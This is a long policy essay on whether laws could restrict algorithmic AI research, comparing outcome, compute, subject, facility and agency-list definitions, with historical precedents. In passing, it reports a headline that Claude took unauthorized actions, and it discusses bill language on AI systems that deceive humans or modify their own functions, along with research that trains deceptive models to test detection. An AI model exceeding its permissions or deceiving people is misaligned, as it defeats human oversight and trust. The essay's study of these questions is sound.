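# Could a law ban AI research that leaves no physical trace?

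## What AI research consists of and what it leaves behind

Proposals to pause AI development usually begin with hardware. The most capable systems come out of large buildings full of specialised chips, where an inspector can count the chips and read the electricity meter. Some proposals would also restrict research into better methods for building AI. Much of that research consists of thinking, writing code and running experiments on equipment that would fit in a cupboard. Whether a law could control it depends first on what the work physically involves and what it leaves behind.

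### Compute and algorithms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training is the computation that sets the parameters. The program predicts a piece of data, compares the prediction with the actual data, adjusts the parameters slightly to do better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do other work. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

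Compute is the field's word for the computing power that goes into either activity. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100, an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of computing power, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip would have needed more than a century. Companies finish such runs in weeks or months by using thousands of chips at once. This makes large training runs conspicuous, which explains the appeal of a compute threshold, a rule that applies only to runs above a stated number of FLOP.

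But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists algorithms and data as inputs alongside compute. Algorithmic progress means any improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with a quarter of the operations, a company can do with its existing chips what would previously have taken four times as many.

Nobody knows the speed of this progress precisely. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and acknowledges that the guess might change from day to day.

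Even at the low estimates, progress in methods weakens a fixed compute threshold. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at C operations while research goes on, and methods improve by a factor r each year. After t years, a run at the cap can achieve what would have taken rᵗ × C operations at the start. After five years, the cap is equivalent to 243 C if r = 3, the rate Scher and colleagues use, and 100,000 C if r = 10. The authorities could keep lowering the cap, but they would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the usual rate.

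This is why people who propose a halt want it to cover algorithms as well as chips. Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. Barnett, Scher and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". The arithmetic doesn't depend on their view of the danger, and it applies to any government that wants its threshold to mean the same thing in five years as it does today.

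The formula probably overstates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that r stays constant when compute stops growing. Epoch AI cites evidence that much of the measured progress came from a few innovations whose benefit increases with the size of the training run. If so, freezing the size of runs would itself slow the gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the mechanism but guesses that the slowdown is small, given how companies seem to measure their own progress. The companies have not published the data needed to settle the question.

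### One idea, from thought to publication

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that models waste much of their training on text they already predict well, and that the training program could skip most of that text. If the idea is right and the company eventually adopts it, each stage of the work leaves something behind, and the people who could notice it differ from stage to stage.

| Stage | What remains | Who could notice from outside |
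|---|---|---|
| A thought | The researcher's memory | Nobody |
| A derivation on a whiteboard | Notes or a photograph, the memory of anyone in the room | Nobody, unless a colleague talks |
| Code | Dated versions in the code archive, instructions typed to an AI assistant | The assistant's provider, if it is an outside service |
| A test on a few chips | Usage logs, files of results, perhaps an invoice | The cloud company, if the chips are rented |
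| A test at scale | The same in bulk, a request for chips, the people who approved it | The cloud company, the power supplier |
| Use in a frontier model | Training code, many informed employees, heavy power use, a better model | Anyone able to test the model |
| Publication | Copies of the paper or code | Everyone |

*Why a research ban?*, which argues for a ban on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that no law can keep scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private. Its case depends instead on making it illegal to publish new algorithms and on tracking down underground networks that share them.

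A stranger would learn very little from the whiteboard, which doesn't mention AI. The researcher writes that if the program picks passage i with probability pᵢ, it must multiply that passage's influence by 1/pᵢ to keep the average correct, and that the result is least noisy when pᵢ is proportional to the size of the correction the passage would cause. A pollster who oversamples small towns uses the same weighting. But calculating the size of a correction takes about as much computation as making it, so the program needs a faster way to estimate it. The researcher can find out whether the estimate is good enough only by testing it on a computer, which leaves records.

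In 2026, the record of AI research begins with the code, because few researchers now write it alone. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described researchers at the company using coding agents (AI programs that write and run code on instruction) throughout the day, often several at once. To use an agent, a researcher has to explain the idea in plain words, which may be logged. Such a log would be far better evidence of the researcher's purpose than a whiteboard. A researcher could avoid it by running a freely available model on a private machine, though that model would probably be weaker.

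The first experiment can be very small. About half the innovations behind two leading models took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls that amount "effectively undetectable". A server with eight such chips draws around ten kilowatts, about as much as a home electric car charger. The experiment leaves logs and result files, but someone has to know which machine to search for them.

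However, practitioners report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in larger ones, while others show their value only at larger scale. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. So the hypothetical researcher has to ask for more chips, and other people have to agree. Scher concludes that anyone trying to push the frontier needs more compute and becomes easier to detect. This need for larger experiments may be the most useful fact for an enforcer, since the untraceable part of research often yields a guess rather than a usable method.

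Once the company builds the idea into a frontier model, the model itself provides some evidence. OpenAI recently published figures for how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Outsiders can tell from the curve that something changed, but not which idea was responsible, or how much of the drop came from methods and how much from compute or data. They have the curve only because OpenAI chose to release it. Scher would treat an unexplained gain in capability only as a reason to investigate, because researchers cannot yet predict what a given input should produce.

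Publication leaves the most obvious trace and the hardest one to undo. A company under a ban would keep its method secret, as companies often already do for commercial reasons. But Scher thinks some people who break the ban might publish out of conviction.

So the phrase "no physical trace" fits only the beginning of the work. Most of the rest leaves abundant records inside the company, though they aren't visible from outside. The November sequel to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes measures of agent use, how researchers spend their time, lines of code changed and experiments run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let the outside evaluator METR examine whether AI was accelerating research there. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the question, reviewing internal performance data, training compute,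 staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 people.

That exercise also shows how much outside assessment depends on the company's consent. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even with good access, METR could not produce a precise answer. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. An inspector enforcing a ban would have stronger powers than METR had, but the company would also have much stronger reasons to hide things.

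Someone working alone with eight privately owned chips might leave evidence on only one hard disk, which they can destroy. Scher expects such people to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach that needs little compute.

When an AI model rather than a person has a research idea, the thinking leaves a physical trace, because inference runs on a chip, draws power and usually produces text that a monitor could read. Scher notes that intensive surveillance of AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. But a model is very easy to copy and may need only a handful of chips, and Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would then lose much of their force. OpenAI said in September that people there still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so for now the research still has human witnesses.

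### Defining, detecting and proving

People who doubt that a research ban could work tend to merge three separate doubts.

One question is whether a legislature can describe the forbidden work clearly enough for a researcher to know what to avoid. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues aims to stop research towards more capable general AI while leaving room for specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but the passage-skipping trick would help with both. Progress that comes from data makes the line even harder to draw. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on the combinations. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. The test was small, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and covered only the early phase of training.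 If the result holds at larger sizes, a ban on better algorithms would miss most of the progress, and a ban on better data would apply to people whose job is to clean up text.

Whether an authority can detect a violation depends on its access and attention, because the evidence sits on private machines and looks like permitted work.

Even a government that knows about banned research may not be able to prove it in court. An intelligence service might intercept a conversation about a secret project but be unable to use it as evidence. A prosecutor who has the code might still have to prove what its author meant to do with it.

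A rule can be strong in one respect and weak in another. A ban on publishing certain algorithms would be easy to police, because the publication itself is the evidence, but it would conflict with free speech protections. A limit on the size of training runs is easy to write, but enforcing it requires an inventory of the world's chips.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

Calls for new restrictions on AI development are building in Washington (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026), and members of Congress have proposed several bills on frontier AI. AI companies have also started to talk about slowing down, which the industry calls "pacing". On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described Anthropic moving around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy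 teams and giving its pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the term later that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), cautioning that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's parameters and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend), and that no incident had prompted it.

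Research at the company continues in the meantime, which may matter more than the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause on AI research and development. In the model, holding back the training run while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low. The estimate comes from one group's model, and the group has a position to defend, but the result follows from the same logic as the formula above, because stopping the visible part achieves little while the methods keep improving.

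Anthropic made a second promise that comes closer to a restriction on research. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The chips may keep running during those two weeks. The rule concerns what people ask the model to do, which satellites and electricity meters can't detect. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept up the practice throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

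Outsiders cannot easily check either promise. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the later phases of training, as it would have done anyway. In the September essay, Amodei proposes to address such doubts by embedding outside evaluators in each company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has begun working with some.

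## Ways to write the ban into law

Anthropic can state its 14-day rule in a sentence because nobody else has to interpret it. A criminal statute has to be clear enough for other people to know which work could send them to prison, and some of them will hire lawyers to look for gaps. Drafters have tried to define what is banned by what an AI system could do, how much computing goes into it, the subject of the research, or the buildings and machines involved, and have also tried leaving the definition to an agency. Most drafts mix these methods.

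### By outcome

The main American example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. They announced it on 3 September 2026 in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), but had not yet released the full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). They introduced the bill on 23 September, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The Senate version is S. 5493.

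The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, but its definition of the term seems to have changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines it in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Stan, the introduced bill requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), likewise refers to systems that exceed human ability, not ones that match it. The difference is big in 2026 because many people would say that the best models already match humans across a broad range of tasks, but far fewer would say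 that they beat humans at most of them.

The summary's words about easy modification would have let published research change the legal status of other people's models. Suppose someone publishes an easy way to make existing models much more capable. The definition wouldn't forbid the publication, but anyone who owns a model the method works on could then easily modify it, and so might possess a prohibited system without having changed anything.

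Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so the bill also prohibits systems that show warning signs of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and using it inside a company counts as deployment. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

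The sponsors have said that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading companies are developing today. If that's right, the bill's separate pause on advanced AI would add little, because the most advanced systems would already be illegal. The sponsors may not have meant this, since their summary describes the new agency supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that some models would be kept afterward, but a court would start from the words of the statute.

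Whether any of this covers research depends largely on the word "develop", which the summary leaves undefined. In ordinary English, working out a derivation on a whiteboard is not developing a system. A professor who worked out the passage-skipping trick and tried it on a small, harmless model would probably not be covered. An engineer who added the same trick to a frontier model with a listed trait would be developing that model, even if their job title were "research scientist". On this reading, the bill restricts research inside the leading companies but mostly not elsewhere.

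The ban could reach further in practice, because the penalties in the summary also apply to anyone who attempts to violate the prohibitions. American courts generally convict someone of an attempt if they intended the crime and took a substantial step towards it. An early experiment might be such a step if the people running it have said publicly that they want to build superintelligence, and many AI companies have announced something close to that. Roll Call also reports that firms would have to submit plans to the new department before development begins, so officials would learn of some research before anyone had built anything.

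The trait about automating research instead restricts a tool. A researcher could still have an idea and test it by hand, but could not use an agent capable of greatly speeding up the work. Casar wants to take this part further. In November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term once and never defines it. A short bill would have to say how much of the work an AI must do before an engineer using a coding assistant counts as taking part in self-improvement. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research, so the bill would have to separate legal from illegal uses of AI within everyday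 work.

These ambiguities matter more because the penalties are severe. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and the "corporate death penalty" for organisations. Criminal liability would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial risk, so lack of intent would not be a complete defence for a company that had seen the risk in its own test results.

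In Britain, the non-profit ControlAI took the same approach and drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### By compute

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues sets its limits by the amount of computation used in training, which avoids judgements about what a system could do. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and requires neither for runs below 10²² FLOP. An engineer can work out which rule applies before starting a run.

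The Sanders–Casar bill also sets a compute threshold, but only for its temporary pause. Stan reports that the pause covers systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. It would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The treaty's threshold is one-tenth of the bill's, so a new training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would violate the treaty but fall outside the bill's pause.

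Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so neither number is based on a measurement of danger. They chose a low threshold because they consider one that is too high much worse than one that is too low, and they expect negotiators to adjust the figure.

A statute would also have to specify which operations count. Companies train models in several phases, use older models to write training text for newer ones, and sometimes combine separately trained models. The treaty counts total training compute, which covers all the phases. It is less clear whether the total should include the operations an older model used to write the text. Leaving them out lets a company move some of the work outside the training run, but including them means someone has to trace the computing history of every dataset.

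The treaty's compute rule is hard to apply to research because it covers runs rather than ideas. Eight H100s working at full speed would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, so most first experiments are too small for the rule to require anything. A laboratory could also do a thousand experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each, which together would use as much computing as one run at the prohibited level. The treaty limits this by prohibiting anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so this limit would affect university departments as well as companies.

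### By subject

Since compute thresholds leave small experiments alone, people who want to stop algorithmic progress have to name the research itself. A treaty text on the website of If Anyone Builds It, closely related to the proposal by Scher and colleagues, does this in its Article VIII. It lists five kinds of restricted research:

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would improve capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use"
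- methods for spreading training over many separate computers, or for training on consumer hardware
- "research into computer artificial intelligence paradigms beyond machine learning"
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Three of these exist mainly to protect the compute rule. Inspectors can enforce that rule by counting chips in large buildings, but this would not be enough if training worked just as well across ten thousand home computers, or if someone learned to make powerful chips in a small factory.

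The item on frontier methods is central to the ban and very broad. It would cover a programmer who finds a way to run a chatbot on half the electricity, because that improves the efficiency of AI use. The list of restricted research is not narrow, although Scher and colleagues describe their restrictions as narrowly targeted and the purpose clause at the start of Article VIII refers to research that advances the frontier or undermines the treaty. The item on other paradigms doesn't even require the research to improve anything. Read literally, it includes work on the kind of rule-based systems that universities have taught for decades.

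Restricting any method that "would" improve capabilities creates a deeper difficulty, because researchers run experiments to find out whether a method does so, and small tests often mislead. Nobody may know, when researchers do the work, whether it is restricted. A law can require them to treat every plausible improvement as restricted, which widens the ban a great deal. Or it can judge by results, which makes the work a crime only if the method succeeds.

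Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, uses intent instead in a draft statute. It defines "frontier AI research and development" as "any activity intended to develop or train" advanced models, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of enabling them to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. A researcher normally knows the purpose of an experiment, even when the result is a surprise. "Activity" also covers earlier work than "develop" does in the Sanders–Casar bill, since reading, deriving and coding are all activities. "Foreseeable" somewhat weakens the protection of requiring intent, because it allows a conviction based on what the researcher should have expected. For example, someone who works on cheaper training for a translation system could foresee, if they thought about it, that a frontier company would use the method.

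Article VIII divides restricted research into Controlled work, which states must monitor and report, and Banned work, which they must prevent. Countries may not share banned research or assist it. Assistance includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing, so a lecture could break the rule. But treaties generally bind states, so each country would have to make violations an offence under its own law. What a researcher in Boston or Shenzhen could legally do would depend on how well that law was drafted.

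### By physical object

Sanders had tried a much more concrete approach six months earlier. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws on product safety, jobs, and the costs to communities, and expressly ended it.

The bill defines an AI data centre as connected buildings and equipment under common ownership or control that meet either of two tests. The use test covers sites used for "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". The engineering test covers sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts that either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use liquid cooling. The engineering test is the clearest rule in any of these drafts, because an electrician could apply it without knowing anything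 about AI. But it would also cover a large supercomputer for weather forecasting, because it ignores what the computers are used for. The use test can cover smaller AI sites that the engineering test misses, but it depends on the phrase "at scale", which the bill doesn't define.

The bill's limit of 20 megawatts is far more than an individual researcher needs. If a server with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts, a site at the limit could power about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips, before allowing for cooling. In a day or two, those chips could complete a training run that the treaty prohibits. The treaty's limit of 16 chips corresponds to about 20 kilowatts, a thousandth of the bill's limit.

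The moratorium would also leave existing data centres running and would not regulate what they compute. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections, but the quarterly reports on each site would cover water, emissions, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, not the models trained there. The bill would restrict research only indirectly, by limiting the chips available for large-scale experiments.

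Its export rule goes further in one respect. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of hardware for AI data centres, or for training or deploying models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. "Hardware" includes any product containing an integrated circuit, so only the buyer's intended use determines which hardware is restricted.

### By an agency's list

A legislature can also write a general prohibition and let officials fill in the details. The treaty text at If Anyone Builds It gives this job to a Research Controls division within a new international agency. The division would interpret the five categories, decide which work is Controlled and which is Banned, answer questions from researchers, and revise the categories and the boundary as conditions change. The Sanders–Casar bill gives a similar rule-making role to its new department.

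An updatable list addresses the problem that drafters can't foresee the next important method. If somebody finds that a neglected kind of algorithm works surprisingly well, the division can add it to the list without reopening the treaty. It can also remove methods, so that people don't stay under a ban because of an outdated guess.

American law already lets officials decide what is a crime within limits set by Congress. Under the Controlled Substances Act, the Attorney General can temporarily add a drug to the schedules to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld that power, finding that Congress had given the Attorney General enough guidance. An agency that decided which AI research to ban would need comparable guidance. A law that stated a purpose, a list of factors and a procedure for appeals might provide it, but one that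 only told the agency to ban "anything that might advance AI" probably would not.

Delegating to an international agency raises a further problem. In 2006, in *NRDC v. EPA*, a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, as law enforceable in American courts. If other courts took the same view of an AI treaty, Congress or a domestic agency would have to adopt each change to the list before anyone in the United States could go to prison for ignoring it. Delegation would then lose some of the speed that makes it attractive.

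A researcher who uses the right to ask whether an idea is restricted has to describe the idea, which could expose it to other countries. Every party to the treaty would have a representative in the Research Controls division, and states would have to make controlled research available to the division for review. An American company asking in good faith about a promising method might therefore be explaining it to Chinese officials, or a Chinese company to American officials. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but the leak could start earlier, when a researcher asks what the law covers.

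### What other laws mean by "research"

Legislatures have defined research many times for other purposes, and a drafter would probably borrow from them before inventing something new.

The Common Rule, the American regulation that protects people who take part in experiments, defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Borrowing the word "systematic" would keep idle thought and casual tinkering out of a ban. The rule also lists activities that it does not count as research, such as journalism and biography, and an AI law could exempt teaching or criticism in the same way. "Generalizable" is less useful, because a company could argue that it was only tuning its own product, not trying to contribute to general knowledge, and so avoid a ban that would still apply to a university.

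Export controls exempt "fundamental research", meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community", provided the researchers haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exemption is meant to keep open science open, which is what people who want to ban AI research worry about. A drafter who copied it out of habit would protect the publications that *Why a research ban?* treats as most important to prevent. The exemption could still suit a modest ban aimed at secret corporate projects.

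The research tax credit seems the most promising source of wording for the ban, although its purpose is to pay people for doing research. To qualify, work must aim to discover information that is "technological in nature" and useful for a new or improved product or process. Substantially all of the work must also be part of a "process of experimentation".

A ban with that wording would cover experiments but not ideas worked out on a whiteboard. Companies that claim the credit must be able to show which projects qualified, so some already sort their work this way. Lawmakers would need to fill two gaps. The credit is for businesses, so the wording would miss non-profits and hobbyists. It also excludes "routine data collection", which a company might stretch to cover much of its work on training data.

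The European Union's AI Act mostly exempts research. It doesn't apply to systems and models that someone develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", or to research, testing or development before a product reaches the market or goes into service. A research ban would have to cover roughly what the Act exempts. If the ban borrowed the word "sole", it would miss most research at AI companies, because hardly any of it has only one purpose.

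A mistake under these laws usually means an ethics review, a licence application or a tax bill. Wording that works tolerably well at those stakes may not be good enough when the penalty is 20 years in prison. The closest precedent for forbidding research is the Allied definitions of 1946.

### Five test cases

The differences between the drafts are easier to see on particular pieces of work.

Suppose a researcher finds a faster algorithm for attention, the part of a transformer that compares each piece of a text with the others and needs steeply more computation as the text gets longer. Another researcher studies how to make models follow instructions more reliably, for safety reasons, and the same training makes them more useful. A mathematician proves a theorem about how quickly a general optimisation method reaches its answer, without mentioning AI. Someone else assembles a better training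 dataset, and a hospital team trains a model that only reads chest X-rays.

If the aim is to stop progress towards more capable general AI, the law should cover the attention algorithm and the dataset, allow the safety study under supervision, and exempt the theorem and the X-ray model. The table compares each definition with that aim.

| Definition | Faster attention algorithm | Safety study that adds capability | Optimisation theorem | Better training dataset | Narrow medical model |
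|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (Sanders–Casar) | Missed, unless someone builds it into a prohibited system | Wrongly banned if the model has a listed trait, otherwise missed | Correctly left alone | Missed, unless someone uses it for a prohibited system | Correctly left alone |
| Compute (treaty thresholds) | Missed in small tests | Missed below 10²² FLOP, supervised up to 10²⁴ | Correctly left alone | Missed until a large run uses it | Left alone, unless the run is very large |
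| Subject (Article VIII) | Covered | Covered, as Controlled or Banned | Possibly covered by mistake | Unclear | Left alone, unless its methods carry over |
| Object (S. 4214) | Missed | Missed | Correctly left alone | Missed | Left alone, unless it needs a new large site |
| Agency list | Covered once listed | Supervised, if the agency chooses | Exempt, if the agency chooses | Covered once listed | Exempt, if the agency chooses |

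The agency option compares well partly because its row describes what officials could do, while the other rows describe what a text already does. An agency could just as easily list the theorem and overlook the dataset.

The Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit possessing a system with the capacity to deceive humans. But people who study deception in AI need models that deceive, and some train such models on purpose to see whether a test can detect the deception. Without an exemption, safety researchers would lose the models they study, while an attention algorithm tested on a small, harmless model would stay legal. A licence could solve this, but the drafters would have to decide whether a company's own safety team qualifies, since its results often improve the product.

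The wording of Article VIII may not cover the dataset. A technique for filtering text is plainly a method used to create frontier models, but a finished collection of text looks more like an ingredient, and a defence lawyer would argue this. Given Patel and Han's results, this gap could be large. Adding "data" to the list would close it, but would also bring in digitised archives, textbook publishers and anyone who corrects errors in an online encyclopedia, unless the ban also depended on what the collection was for.

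The theorem is hard to classify because its use in AI may come years after it is proved. The mathematician has improved no frontier model and may never have used one. Two years later, an engineer at an AI company might read the proof and use it to halve the cost of training. Article VIII restricts the engineer's work. By then the theorem would be in libraries, and the Research Controls division would have to decide whether the theorem and the teaching of it had become restricted too.

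A compute rule could ban even the medical model, because a specialised model can take as much compute to train as a general one. ESM3, a specialised protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, according to its developers, which is right at the treaty's threshold for prohibition. An exemption for specialised models would protect it but would reopen the argument about what counts as general.

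### Broad words and lists that age

Lawyers commonly object that nobody can apply outcome definitions in advance. If a law bans systems that beat humans in "most domains", someone has to decide which domains exist, whether accountancy counts as one or as twelve, and whether the human is an average adult or a specialist. Because AI models are very good at some tasks and oddly poor at others, a company's lawyers could always find a list of domains on which the model falls short, and a prosecutor could find one on which it doesn't. The bill's second definition, a system able to disempower humanity, is even harder to apply in advance, because the only conclusive demonstration is the event the law exists to prevent. A judge might also find such wording unconstitutionally vague. Even if it survived, cautious universities would avoid research anywhere near the legal limit, while well-funded companies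 litigated over where that limit lies.

People who favour broad wording reply that the alternative is a list of methods, which would go out of date. The history of AI supports them. The treaty text at If Anyone Builds It mentions AlphaGo, a leading system of 2016, which doesn't fit neatly into the training phases engineers talk about now. Even a careful list of the dangerous methods of 2016 would have missed the transformer, which appeared the following year.

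People can also design around a precise list. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 named particular guns and described others by features such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed some of the features and kept selling similar rifles. AI developers could adapt faster than gunmakers, since changing an algorithm enough to escape a description may take an afternoon.

One compromise would be to borrow from drug law. Chemists kept altering banned drugs slightly to produce legal ones, so in 1986 Congress passed the Federal Analogue Act. It treats a substance intended for human consumption as banned if, among other conditions, its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on the strictest schedules. An AI statute could likewise ban listed methods and anything substantially similar to them. This standard would be harder to apply to algorithms, because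 they have no agreed structure to compare, and experts argue even about molecules, whose structures can be compared on paper. The passage-skipping trick, for example, is mathematically close to a pollster's weighting and practically close to other ways of saving compute, and a court could base its decision on either resemblance.

Defining a banned algorithm precisely can also help people build it, a problem that drug schedules hardly face. Anyone can read the name of a banned drug without learning how to make it, but a sufficiently exact description of an algorithm is most of the algorithm. If an agency listed "skipping passages in proportion to an easily computed estimate of the correction they would cause", honest researchers would know what to avoid, but everyone else would learn that the idea was worth trying.

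## Licensing researchers: the Allied ban in occupied Germany and Japan

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union occupied Germany after the Second World War and governed it jointly through the Control Council. On 29 April 1946 their commanders signed the Council's Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research*. It banned some research outright and allowed the rest only in establishments that an Allied commander had authorised. Licensing the places where people did research let the Allies control it without describing every dangerous idea.

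O'Reagan (2014), in *Science, Technology, and Know-How*, credits Roger Adams, a chemist from the University of Illinois, with helping to draft the law. The law was milder than the proposal of a French committee on inventions, which wanted the eventual peace treaty to forbid Germans to do any research.

### What the law required

The law treated applied and fundamental research differently. Applied research meant putting scientific knowledge to industrial use, taking fundamental results to the pilot-plant or engineering stage, improving a manufacturing process, or testing new devices. Fundamental research meant work "of an exploratory character" aimed at finding new knowledge, theories or laws of nature, or new compounds and materials.

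The Control Council (1946) put nine items on Schedule A, the list of banned applied research. They included nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rockets and jet engines, shipbuilding, and "all electronic methods of coding", which then meant encryption, not programming. Applied research on Schedule B items needed a zone commander's written permission. These items included vacuum tubes, synthetic rubber, ball bearings and other things that a peaceful economy needs as much as an army does (Control Council, 1946).

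The drafters combined several ways of defining restricted research, much as drafters of AI bills do now. They sorted radio research by purpose, so an engineer could not work on detecting aircraft but could ask permission to work on telephone links. They set a threshold of 50% concentration for hydrogen peroxide, a rocket fuel. For certain chemicals, they banned research into manufacture but allowed research into use with permission.

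| Type of research | Rule |
|---|---|
| Applied, military or on Schedule A | Banned |
| Applied, on Schedule B | Written permission needed |
| Applied, on any other subject | Written notice before starting |
| Fundamental, "wholly or primarily" military | Banned |
| Fundamental, needing installations useful for military applied research | Banned |
| Other fundamental research on a Schedule A subject | Written notice before starting |
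| All other fundamental research | No advance notice |

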